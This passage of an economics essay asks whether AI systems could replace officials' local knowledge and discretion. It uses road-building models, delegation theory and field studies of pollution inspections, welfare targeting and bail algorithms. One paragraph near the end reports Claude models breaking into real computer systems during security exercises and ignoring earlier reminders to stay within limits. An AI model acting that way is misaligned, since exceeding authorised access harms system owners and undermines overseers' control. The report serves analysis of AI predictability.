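A government planner could also experiment, for example by opening 1,000 trial cafés and closing the ones that stay empty. Boettke, Candela and Truitt's best answer is that central planning reduces the number of people who can spot an opportunity. They add that private firms can use AI too, and that together they will always use more knowledge than one planning board with a powerful computer. This is plausible for new products but less convincing for the gritting lorries, since 100 foremen with excellent computers would still send too much salt to some places if nobody coordinated them. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reject the claim that advances in computing make no difference to whether planning could work.

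In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli tries to prove that no AI could ever replace the market. He sorts agents into three kinds. A speed camera is *active*, because it responds to its surroundings in a fixed way. A chess program is *reactive*, because it works out how to reach a goal somebody else set. An entrepreneur is *proactive*, because he sets new goals, such as selling a remote control for washing machines before anyone has asked for one. Martinelli argues that governments and AI systems are at best reactive, since their goals come from voters, officials, programmers or training data. A planned economy would therefore have nobody to set new goals.

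The distinction is less sharp than Martinelli needs it to be. He says entrepreneurs set new goals to make a profit, but an AI system told to make a profit could also decide to sell a remote control. Claude chose its own stock when it ran Anthropic's shop, though not very profitably. Martinelli adds that general AI, which might be proactive, is not foreseeable. That claim already looks dated, as he made it when ChatGPT was his example of an advanced system. His argument that a central plan can't accommodate people who depart from it is more durable, because it applies whether or not an AI wrote the plan. But he argues only against planning a whole economy, and he says governments can still steer parts of it.

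### If people stop looking

A machine that decides well may also reduce the amount of local knowledge there is to collect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that central control could weaken people's reasons to learn. Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar examine this in a February 2026 working paper, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, described in Neosimbionte's *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*. In their model, a good decision needs both shared general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. People who make the effort to learn gain knowledge mainly about their own situation, but also add a little to the shared stock. If AI advice is accurate enough, and people readily cut back their effort in response, hardly anyone adds to the stock and it runs down.

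Suppose the town's AI system takes over deciding which streets to mend. It starts with everything the engineer and the foremen know. They used to walk the streets because they had to make these decisions, and now they have no reason to. If a fifth of the system's still-correct information goes out of date each year and nobody replaces it, only about half will be correct after three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The decisions would look good at first, so the council might dismiss the people who could have kept the information up to date.

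The loss is not inevitable. As Neosimbionte objects, people learn for reasons other than efficiency. Residents will still know that water stands at the bottom of the hill, because they drive through it, and sensors could replace some of the walking. But the town would have to pay for the sensors and for people to visit the places the sensors miss, whereas it used to get much of this knowledge free as a by-product of the engineer's job.

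### Knowing when to ask

A system that lacks local knowledge can still decide well if it recognises the gap and asks someone. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a similar ability with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. In autumn 2026, the firm put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

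Suppose Gemini 4 Argon and an imaginary rival with a rate of 60% each answered 70 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 30, the rival would get 18 wrong and admit that it did not know 12, while Gemini 4 Argon would get about one wrong and admit that it did not know 29. A town would be much safer with Gemini 4 Argon, provided somebody had time to look into those 29 questions.

Companies can probably train models to guess less. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing to tests that reward right answers without penalising wrong ones. In late 2025 the guessing rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 88%, according to *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*, so Google's models improved greatly in about a year. But a model with a low rate may still know little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the 2026 list, at 8%, while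 Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest share of correct answers, at 79%.

The test is also easier than making decisions in office, because the model is given the question. An AI system that reads three bids for a road contract isn't asked about a filled-in ditch. If someone asked whether the road floods in March, a careful model would say that it didn't know and suggest a site visit. But because the file looks complete, the system may never raise the question itself.

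## When an honest but uninformed ruler beats an informed but biased one

The town engineer knows that the road floods in March, which the AI system does not know, but he may have his own reasons for wanting a more expensive road. Economists have studied this choice between an uninformed decision-maker and a biased one since the 1970s. A small model from that work shows how large the bias has to be before the uninformed decision-maker is the better choice.

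### One road, one number

Suppose a road needs between 5 centimetres of asphalt (on rock) and 15 (on wet clay), with every thickness in that range equally likely. Put this range on a scale from 0 to 1, so that each 0.1 is one centimetre. The engineer has walked the site and knows the right number, but he wants one higher by *b*. This is his *bias*, the gap between the decision an official wants and the one that is best for the public. He might be getting a kickback on every tonne, or expect blame for cracks but not for the cost. These cases are equivalent in the model, because only the size of the gap affects the road.

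The loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and the right one, so a two-centimetre error produces four times the loss of a one-centimetre error. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) analyse this set-up in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*.

A machine with no bias and no knowledge of the site does best by always choosing 0.5, or 10 centimetres. Its average loss is then 1/12 (about 0.083), the variance of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its typical error is the square root of that, 0.289, or almost three centimetres. These figures assume that the machine has the right aims as well as being honest. If its objective shifts every decision by *m*, the average loss rises to 1/12 + *m*².

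### The machine asks the engineer

The machine could ask the engineer for the right number. If it took his answer at face value, he would add *b* to the right number, and if it subtracted *b* to correct for this, he would add 2*b*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in such situations the informed party can credibly report only a range that contains the number.

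A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the simplest case, in which the engineer says only "low" or "high". Let *t* be the dividing line. After "low" the machine chooses the middle of the lower range, *t*/2, and after "high" the middle of the upper range, (1 + *t*)/2. If the right number is exactly *t*, the engineer must be indifferent between the two answers. The number he wants, *t* + *b*, therefore has to lie halfway between the machine's two choices:

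*t* + *b* = *t*/2 + 1/4, so *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line is 0.3, and the machine chooses an asphalt level of either 0.15 or 0.65. An engineer whose road needs 0.25 would like 0.35. He says "low" because exaggerating would get him 0.65, which is further above what he wants than 0.15 is below it.

The average loss with two ranges is 1/48 + *b*², or 0.031 at a bias of 0.1. A smaller bias allows a finer report, and below 1/12 the engineer can credibly distinguish three ranges. If the bias is 1/4 or more, no dividing line makes his report credible. He would say "high" whatever he had found, so his report gives the machine no information and its loss is 0.083 again.

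This hurts the engineer too. His expected loss is the machine's plus *b*², or 0.041 at a bias of 0.1. If he could commit to telling the truth, it would be only 0.01.

Longer conversations help very little when the bias is small. The best possible result at 0.1 is a loss of 0.030 instead of 0.031. At a bias of 0.3, where a single answer is worthless, a go-between that garbles the engineer's answer can help. By Goltsman and colleagues' formulas, it should work as follows:

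- If the engineer reports a number below 0.133, the go-between recommends 0.3.
- If he reports a higher number, it recommends 0.567 most of the time, but 0.3 about 13% of the time.

The machine follows both recommendations because each equals the average of the right numbers for the roads that receive it. The engineer admits that a road needs little asphalt because he will still get 0.3. Without the random errors, "low" would get him only 0.067, and he would say it only if the road needed less than about 0.017. The loss falls from 0.083 to 0.070, the lowest that any go-between can achieve if the machine remains free to ignore its recommendations.

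### The engineer decides

If the engineer decides alone, every road is too thick by *b* and the loss is *b*². At a bias of 0.1 that is 0.010, about a third of the loss when the machine asks him and then decides. With two ranges, the loss from asking is 1/48 + *b*², which is 1/48 more than the loss from letting him choose, and finer reports do not reverse the ranking. In this model, the town does better to let the engineer decide whenever the machine could learn anything from his answer to a single question.

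In a more general model, Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) similarly finds that a principal does better to hand control to an informed agent than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest between them is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. This counts against a popular compromise in which officials propose and a machine approves or rejects.

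A limit fixed in advance works better than a veto. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Bengt Holmström proved in 1977 that the best rule in this setting lets the official choose freely within an interval. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano extended the analysis in 1991. The engineer's bias is always upwards, so only the top of the interval matters, and the best cap is 1 − *b*.

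The cap should equal the average right number on the roads where the engineer would like to exceed it. A cap of 1 − *b* meets this condition, because he wants to exceed it whenever the right number is above 1 − 2*b*, and the numbers between 1 − 2*b* and 1 average 1 − *b*. At a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9, or 14 centimetres, and it restrains him on a fifth of roads. At a bias of 0.3, the cap is 0.7, or 12 centimetres, and it restrains him on three fifths.

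The loss has two parts. On the share 1 − 2*b* of roads where the cap does not bind, the error is always *b*, which contributes (1 − 2*b*)*b*². On the rest, the error runs evenly from *b* too much to *b* too little, which contributes 2*b*³/3. For any bias up to 1/2, the total is

*b*² − 4*b*³/3

Goltsman and colleagues proved that if the town cannot pay for information, no other binding rule does better, even one that uses random draws.

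The machine must not lift the cap for an engineer who pleads special circumstances. At a bias of 0.1, every engineer whose road needs more than 0.8 would gain from a higher cap, so they would all plead. The machine must also leave an engineer's choices below the cap alone, which may be harder. When he chooses 0.5, it can work out that the right number is 0.4. If it corrects him, he will ask for 0.6 next time, and the town is back to asking for his advice instead of letting him decide. To keep the benefit of his knowledge, the machine has to knowingly let him lay a centimetre too much on four roads out of five.

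### The four arrangements compared

The table gives the average loss under each arrangement.

| Who decides | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Machine, after one answer from the engineer | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Engineer, without limits | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Engineer, below a cap of 1 − *b* | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

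The honest but uninformed machine beats the unrestrained engineer only when his bias exceeds about 0.29, which is the machine's own typical error. A bias of that size adds almost three centimetres to every road, on a scale from 5 to 15. Capped discretion does best when the bias is 0.1 or 0.3. When the bias is 0.5, it ties with the machine, because the engineer wants at least 0.5 on every road and always chooses the cap.

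These figures suggest that an incorruptible machine would often be more useful for enforcing the cap than for choosing the thickness. An asphalt supplier could not bribe it to make an exception, although anyone who could change its instructions could still raise the limit. The cap makes little difference when the bias is small, but at a bias of 0.3 it removes 40% of the unrestrained engineer's loss. Field experiments have tested the same trade-off with real officials.

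The exact crossover depends on how errors are scored. If the loss were the distance from the right number, the machine's average loss would be 0.25 and the engineer's would be *b*, so the machine would do better when *b* is above 0.25 instead of 0.29.

The machine's data matters much more. Suppose old repair records let it narrow the right thickness to a range of width *w*. Its loss falls to *w*²/12, and it beats the unrestrained engineer once *w* is less than about 3.5 times his bias. If he adds one centimetre, the range must be narrower than about 3.5 centimetres. A capped engineer remains worth having until *w* falls to twice his bias, or two centimetres here. Below that width, the harm from his bias outweighs the benefit of his knowledge. So the better the data an AI can collect, the less bias a town should tolerate in its officials.

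### Ways to get a truthful report

The ranking also changes if the town can make lying expensive. Goltsman and colleagues rule out payments, but suppose the machine lays exactly the thickness the engineer reports, *r*, and pays him a bonus of 2*b*(1 − *r*). Exaggerating then costs him enough of the bonus to cancel his gain from thicker asphalt, so he tells the truth and the loss falls to zero.

However, the average bonus is *b*, so at a bias of 0.1 the town pays an average of 0.1 to remove a loss of 0.009, if money and road quality are measured in the same units. The scheme makes sense only if the town can deduct the expected bonus from his basic salary. If his bias comes from a kickback, the supplier can also respond by raising the kickback.

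Ambrus and Egorov (2009) consider what a principal can do when payments are limited. It can require tedious paperwork for certain choices, such as a ten-page justification for any road thicker than 12 centimetres. The paperwork is pure waste, but it can discourage exaggeration. The town then has to offer engineers more to accept a job with so much form-filling. The method also works only if the forms take effort, and a chatbot can now write ten pages in a minute.

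Evidence that the engineer cannot fake would be more powerful. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a line of theory, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, which assumes that people can withhold information but not lie. Suppose the engineer can submit a sealed soil sample that reveals the right number. The machine announces that it will treat a missing sample as a 0 and lay 5 centimetres. An engineer whose road needs 0.4 wants 0.5, but he would much rather have 0.4 than 0, so he submits the sample. The same reasoning applies to every other road, so the machine learns the right number for each one without paying him.

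This depends on how the machine responds to a missing sample. If it assumed the sample was average and chose 0.5, every engineer whose road needed less than 0.5 would withhold his sample if he preferred 0.5 to what the road actually needed. With a bias of 0.1, that means every road that needs between 0.3 and 0.5.

A second informant with the opposite bias can also help. The town treasurer might know the site as well as the engineer does but want every road thinner by *b*. If the two must agree on a number and have equal bargaining power, the compromise that minimises their combined squared loss is exactly the right thickness. This doesn't work if their biases are unequal. If the engineer wants 0.1 too much and the treasurer 0.3 too little, they will settle on a road 0.1 too thin. It also fails if the asphalt supplier pays both of them to favour thicker roads.

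### When the bias or the odds are unknown

So far the town has known the engineer's bias exactly. Suppose instead it knows only that the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The best single cap is then 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, which is 0.776. That is closer to the strict cap of 0.7 than to the lenient one of 0.9, because large biases do disproportionate harm. In this example, not knowing the bias raises the average loss only slightly, from 0.031 with the right cap for each engineer to 0.033 with the single cap.

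A town could also offer engineers a choice of rules and hope that their picks reveal their bias. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that one cap for everybody is better when the principal's losses rise steeply enough with the size of the error. If the town does not know which way an official leans, it may need a floor as well as a cap. Laussel and Long (2019) reach that result for a constitution that limits a future politician whose preferences are unknown, and find that the permitted range should be wider when circumstances are harder to predict.

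The best rule also depends on which thicknesses are likely to be needed. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with a bias of 0.1. In road terms, half the sites might be on rock and need a thickness of 0.4, while the other half are on clay and need 0.9. The town should then permit only those two thicknesses. The engineer would like 0.5 on rock and 1.0 on clay, but the nearest permitted thickness is the one each site needs, so he chooses correctly. The loss is zero, compared with 0.005 under the best cap.

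A town with no idea which numbers are likely might want a rule that limits the worst-case damage. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) find that the best fixed rule of this kind lets the engineer choose anything from 0 to 1 if his bias is at most 1/2, and fixes the answer at 1/2 if his bias is larger. A tighter cap does not improve the worst case, because he can still add his full bias to some road beneath the cap.

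At a bias of 0.5, either fixed rule risks a loss of 0.25, but random limits do better. Suppose the town draws lots, with a one-third chance that the thickness must be 0.25 and a two-thirds chance that the engineer may choose anything from 0.5 to 1. No road then has an expected loss above 0.19. The best rule lowers this maximum to about 0.17. It always offers a default of 0.41, forbids anything between 0.41 and 0.59, and sometimes allows a range of higher thicknesses whose limits vary at random. The forbidden gap stops the engineer from choosing slightly more than the default on roads that need little asphalt.

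The gain almost disappears when the bias is small. At a bias of 0.1, the formula from He and colleagues gives a worst-case loss only about 0.01% below that of an engineer who decides without limits. A town that knows its engineer is nearly unbiased loses very little by letting him decide freely, even if it knows nothing about the ground.

### Whether anyone still walks the site

This model assumes that the engineer already knows the right thickness, but real engineers have to inspect the ground to find out. Ball and Gao study an official who must make an effort to learn, and find that if the official's bias is small enough, the principal should forbid the choice the official would make without investigating, along with those close to it. An engineer who can't simply choose a middling thickness has more reason to inspect the ground. In some cases, the principal even prefers an official with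 a small bias to one with none, because it can penalise ignorance with less loss to itself.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask how an AI system affects this effort. In their model, an organisation must choose one of several projects without knowing which is good. The AI has a fixed probability of finding the project that is best for the organisation. A human agent prefers a different project, and their probability of finding out about the projects depends on their effort. Whoever has authority makes the choice, and follows the other's suggestion only if their own search fails.

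The human tries less hard when the AI has authority, because the effort then matters only if the AI fails. Athey and colleagues compare this to falling asleep at the wheel. Even a human who keeps authority tries less hard as the AI improves, because they can fall back on its suggestion.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the best project is worth 1 to the town and the engineer's favourite is worth 0.8, while the engineer values the town's best project half as much as his own favourite. The table uses one of Athey and colleagues' formulas for the cost of effort, where effort is the probability that the engineer learns about the projects.

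| AI finds the best project | Effort if the engineer decides | Value to the town | Effort if the AI decides | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 30% of the time | 0.85 | 0.725 | 0.70 | 0.692 |
| 60% of the time | 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.40 | 0.728 |
| 90% of the time | 0.55 | 0.845 | 0.10 | 0.908 |

An AI that succeeds 60% of the time leaves this town worse off than having no AI, whoever has authority. With authority, it has to succeed at least 75% of the time to be worth using. At 90% it is clearly the better decision-maker, even though the engineer has almost stopped looking into the projects. The example generously assumes that the engineer would always find out about the projects if he had no AI to fall back on. A weak AI would do less harm in a town whose engineer was already neglecting his job.

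Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes want a worse AI than it could have. If the AI has the final say, making it deliberately unreliable keeps people alert. If a person has the final say, the organisation might even choose what they call an antagonistic AI, whose suggestions that person dislikes, so that they work harder to avoid relying on it. Using an antagonistic AI seems risky for a government, since an engineer who resents the system might also ignore its good advice.

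This model uses a single success rate for the AI, but a real system's rate would vary with the question. It might be over 90% for comparing three bids and close to zero for noticing a filled-in ditch that no record mentions. A town could let the AI decide the first kind of question and leave the second to the engineer.

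## What field experiments show about rules and local discretion

In the road model, the honest but uninformed machine beat the engineer only if his bias was larger than the machine's typical error. Both are hard to measure in a real office, but economists have compared fixed rules with officials' own judgment in factories, villages and courts. The rules were much simpler than a modern AI system, and one was just a lottery.

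### Taking discretion away, and adding it

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, in western India, can close a factory or cut off its electricity. Its staff decide which factories to inspect, so an owner might pay them to stay away. Choosing the factories by lottery would remove the opportunity for such bribes.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tried this with 960 industrial plants. Half were inspected as before, and the other half also received extra inspections that the board could not choose. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, each plant in the second half got a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. That makes about three visits a year (1 + 3 × 0.66), compared with an average of about 1.2 in the year before the trial.

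The extra visits achieved very little. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* reports that, among plants that had not also received a reminder letter, 59.5% of pollution readings met the legal standard without extra visits. Extra visits raised this by about 2.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The officials who decided on punishments did not know which group a report came from, so they were not just ignoring reports from the random visits.

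Duflo and colleagues think the random visits went to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to visit, half got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, and mild polluters had little reason to fear punishment. At each stage where the board could have acted against a plant, it left the plant alone about 83% of the time. In simulations based on the trial, visits that the board chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

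The board managed this even though it had poor information about pollution. Suppose 5 out of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the board can make 20 visits. If it picks plants at random, it will find one extreme polluter on average. An inspector who picks 20 plants by judgment and finds three does three times as well, even though the other 17 visits go to plants that aren't extreme polluters.

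This doesn't prove that the inspectors were honest. The simulations assume that the board sent them wherever they would reduce pollution most, so they probably can't distinguish an inspector who took money to skip a dirty plant from one who didn't know it was dirty. Even if some inspectors did favours, their choices were still far better than a lottery's. But a lottery is easy to beat. A rule that sent inspectors to the plants with the worst past readings would use some of the board's knowledge, and an AI system with reliable sensors on every chimney might have better information than the board does.

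*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in Punjab, Pakistan, that tested the opposite change, giving officials more freedom. Two of the economists involved had also measured waste in Italy. The trial covered 600 officers in 26 districts who bought ordinary supplies for public offices and needed a separate accounts office to approve their spending. Some officers, chosen at random, received cash they could spend without prior approval, and the accounts office could demand fewer documents from them. Others were offered bonuses for good value, some got both, and the rest got neither.

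Giving officers more freedom cut prices by about 9% without reducing quality. It helped most where the accounts office tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses did little on average, but they worked where approvals came promptly, presumably because officers there could act on the incentive.

The checks in Punjab were meant to stop officers from stealing, but the checkers had their own reasons to delay. A town might get much of the same benefit by keeping the limits on its officers and letting software approve routine purchases in seconds.

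### Formulas against neighbours and chiefs

A government that wants to help poor families often cannot check their incomes, because the families work for cash and keep no records. It can instead use a *proxy means test*, a formula that estimates a household's spending from things a surveyor can see, such as its roof or a motorbike. Or it can ask local people to choose who gets help. They may know that a family with a large house has just lost its main earner to illness, but they may also favor their own relatives.

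Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, compared the two methods in one neighbourhood, averaging 54 households, in each of 640 Indonesian villages. The government was giving the poorest households a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. In a third of the villages, chosen at random, it chose recipients using a formula with 49 indicators. In another third, villagers met and ranked every household by placing name cards along a string. The remaining villages used a hybrid, in which villagers ranked the households and the government then applied the formula to those near the bottom.

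The government counted a household as poor if it spent less than about $2 per person a day. By that measure, the formula misclassified 30% of households, and the villagers' error rate was about 3 percentage points higher. Most of the villagers' extra mistakes involved households close to the $2 line, and they were at least as good as the formula at finding the very poor. In a simulation of a larger programme that paid about $10 a month, selection by formula reduced the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% and selection by villagers reduced it to 32.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

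The comparison in Malawi was less favourable to local people. *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting* (Basurto, Dupas and Robinson, 2020) is an observational study of 1,559 households in 61 villages. Hereditary chiefs largely decided who got subsidised fertiliser and seed, and who got food aid after a drought in 2012. Basurto and colleagues worked out who would have received the same number of subsidies under a formula, then compared the chiefs' and the formula's choices with the households spending least on food. The table shows the percentage of households that wrongly received a subsidy. An equal percentage wrongly missed out, because the number of subsidies was fixed.

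| Subsidy | Chiefs | Formula from the same survey | Formula from a national survey | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm supplies, 2011 | 15.8 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| Farm supplies, 2012 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| Food, 2012 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 14.5 | 16.2 |

The chiefs made about as many mistakes as a lottery would have. But in 2012 their mistakes were less serious, because they mostly swapped households close to the cutoff. The formula did better on both counts, though its lead on food aid could be due to chance. Its 2011 results overstate its accuracy, because Basurto and colleagues used the same survey to build the formula and to test it. By 2012, its lead on farm supplies had shrunk from 5.5 points to 3.5.

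The chiefs favoured their relatives, who were 6 percentage points more likely than similar households to get farm supplies and 12 points more likely to get food. But this did little damage, because the relatives were as poor as everyone else, or slightly poorer. In Indonesia, Alatas and colleagues tested for favouritism by opening half the meetings to everyone and limiting the rest to a few people the local head had picked. Mistakes were equally common in both kinds of meeting, and leaders' families were less likely to get the money through the meetings than under the formula. However, the Indonesian payment was worth $3 and the Malawian food package about $72, and neighbours might be less fair when much more money is at stake, as with a road contract.

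The chiefs also used information that the formula left out. Households that had recently suffered a drought or flood were 8 percentage points more likely to get food from a chief, but hardly more likely to qualify under the formula. The formula was based on things like land and education, which do not change when a crop fails. Household circumstances in these villages changed quickly, so a family's food spending in one survey was only a rough guide to its spending in the next.

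With farm supplies, the chiefs seem to have had a different aim. Basurto and colleagues found that the chiefs gave more to households whose harvests would gain most from fertiliser. A widow too frail to farm may be poorer than her neighbour, but a sack of fertiliser would grow more food on the neighbour's field. If the neighbour then shares the harvest, the widow may be better off too. Such sharing was common. In the previous 90 days, 58% of households had received something from other villagers, and the chiefs favoured productive farmers mainly in the villages that shared the most. In the table, each of these choices counts as a mistake if the farmer was not among the poorest.

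The Indonesian villagers, too, partly disagreed with the government about what poverty is. For example, they considered widowed households poorer than others that spent the same amount, and they put more weight on how much a family could earn. Their rankings matched households' descriptions of their own poverty better than the formula did, and they made 60% fewer complaints than people in the villages that used the formula. Complaints matter to a government that needs local cooperation. In an earlier national programme, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of anger over who was on the list.

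So the formula's 3-point lead depends partly on who defines poverty. A government could add points for widows to its formula, but it would first have to learn that villagers cared about widowhood and then decide whether they were right.

The hybrid had about the same error rate as the villagers alone and left people hardly more satisfied than the formula did. It was also the most expensive method, at $166 a village compared with $146 for the formula and $65 for the meeting. The hybrid's poor results resemble the theoretical result that keeping a veto over an informed official usually does more harm than good. People may see little point in spending an evening on a ranking that a computer will then revise.

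There may be better ways to combine rules and local discretion. Villagers ranked households more accurately than the formula at the start of a meeting but got worse as it went on, probably because they tired during meetings that lasted 1.7 hours on average. Software could shorten the meetings by choosing the few most informative comparisons. The government could also let people apply for aid themselves. *Targeting the poor*, a report by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues for 3ie, an organisation that evaluates aid programmes, found that inviting Indonesian villagers to apply reached poorer people than the formula did, at a lower administrative cost.

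### Judges who overrule a risk score

Human judgement did much worse in a study of American bail hearings, where judges decide whether defendants can go home before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges are supposed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, meaning few missed court dates or arrests for new crimes. For each defendant, an algorithm gave the judge a risk score and a recommendation, which the judge could overrule. The cases ran from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

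It is hard to tell whether overruling the algorithm helped, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got round this by studying judges who received cases almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The behavior of defendants under a judge who releases nearly everyone therefore shows roughly how the people whom stricter judges detain would behave. They estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions and released the same share of defendants as each judge. Without matching the share, a lenient judge would look like a bad predictor.

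On average, overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked which recommendations to overrule at random. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates or only new violent crime.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They used the recorded facts in much the same way as their colleagues, so their advantage probably came from information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people,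 with no detectable fall in misconduct.

The judges could all see and hear the defendant, but most would have done better to ignore this local knowledge. The same could be true of a town engineer who is sure he can spot a good road firm by talking to its owner.

A court could let only the best judges overrule the algorithm, but it would have trouble identifying them from their credentials. The better judges resembled the others in experience and politics, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The court would need to track each judge's decisions and their outcomes over enough cases to separate skill from luck.

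An algorithm's recommendation can also influence a decision that is left to a human. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) reports that judges in Kentucky made different bail decisions when an algorithm's risk predictions came with recommendations, even though the predictions were the same. In the study behind the article, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges felt safer releasing someone when they could share the blame with an algorithm if the release went wrong.

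### Why discretion helped in some places

These results fit the road model fairly well. The rule in Gujarat used no information about the plants, so even poorly informed inspectors did much better. The Indonesian formula explained about 48% of the variation in household spending, so its typical error was still about 72% as large as if it had assumed every household was average (the square root of 1 − 0.48 is 0.72). In the road model, the same improvement would reduce the machine's typical error from almost three centimetres to about two, so the machine would do better than any unrestrained engineer who added more than two centimetres.

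Favouritism did less harm than one might expect because of whom it helped. A chief who favours his relatives does little harm to the poor if those relatives are just as poor. Favouritism is more dangerous when an engineer gives a road contract to his brother-in-law, because there is no reason to expect him to build roads as well as the best bidder.

Bail judges may have done badly partly because they rarely learn from their mistakes. A judge who detains a harmless person never finds out. Villagers see each other every day, so they would soon hear if a starving family had been left off the list. The judges also had a precise legal goal, and the algorithm predicted the same outcome that Angelova and colleagues used to score them. The villagers and chiefs were scored lower for pursuing their own aims, which the government might have accepted if asked.

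Road contracts have some features of each case. The town finds out in a few years whether the winning firm built a good road, but never learns how the losing firms would have done, so an engineer could reject good firms for his entire career without knowing it. For standard jobs, a formula based on price and past performance might well choose better than he does, just as the algorithm made better decisions than most judges. His knowledge is more likely to help in choosing which roads to inspect, a task similar to that of the inspectors in Gujarat.

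### What a stronger AI would change

A modern AI system could use far more information than these formulas did. The Indonesian formula used 49 facts about each household, and the best formula Basurto and colleagues could build from their own survey in Malawi explained only 32% of the variation in food spending. A better model with the same data would still miss a recent flood, but a system that phoned each household every month could learn about it. A court could also record defendants' finances and health problems and give them to the algorithm, which would reduce the best judges' advantage.

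But people would have a reason to mislead such a system, like the towns that inflate their pothole counts to get more asphalt. The Malawian formula was not used to decide who received aid, so nobody gained by hiding livestock from the surveyors, and the $3 at stake in Indonesia was hardly worth lying for. The formulas might therefore do worse in permanent use than these studies suggest. A system that relied on phone calls would be even easier to deceive, because no surveyor would be there to check things like the roof.

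The formulas also had an advantage over a modern AI system because they used fixed weights. The Indonesian government set these for each district in advance, so two households in the same district with the same 49 answers got the same score. A language model that reads a family's whole file and forms an overall judgement has something closer to an official's discretion. It might notice the illness that a formula would miss, but it could also give weight to irrelevant details, as most of the judges did. The success of simple formulas is therefore weak evidence that such a model would do well, and a government would have to test the model against both the formula and the officials.

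## What follows when behaviour is fixed in advance

Some software is as predictable as the Indonesian formula because its programming fixes what it does. A language model's behaviour isn't fixed in this way, so an AI official built on one would be less predictable than people often assume.

### Written rules, training and instructions

Bihar's automatic payment system followed a written rule. A programmer who reads the code of such a system can predict what it will do with any entry an official makes, including those it will handle badly.

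A language model's developers write a training program rather than writing the model's behaviour directly. The program adjusts billions of numerical values until the model's answers score well. Those values then stay the same until somebody trains the model again, so its behaviour is fixed in one sense. But nobody can look through them and find the model's rule for choosing road contractors. A town can learn how the model behaves only by testing it, and the results may not hold for cases it hasn't tested.

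The operator's instructions are much easier to read than the model's values, but reading them doesn't reveal how reliably the model will follow them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In one experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the limits of the task at points where Claude Mythos 5 had been about to do something harmful. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but stopped only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule written into a payment system would work equally well in either position.

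A town can combine these methods. It could let a language model recommend a contractor, but have ordinary software reject any contract above 200,000 euros. The model's recommendation would still be hard to predict, but the town would know the maximum price in advance.

### A promise about taxes

Being predictable can be worth more than being free to do what seems best. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that picks the best policy afresh each year can do worse than one bound by a rule, even if it knows exactly how its policies work and wants only what its citizens want.

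The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) explains the problem using taxes on savings and wages. Suppose a country needs to raise 168 million euros. Without taxes, its people would save 100 million and earn 700 million. Each percentage point of tax on savings reduces saving by 1 million, and each point on wages reduces earnings by 7 million.

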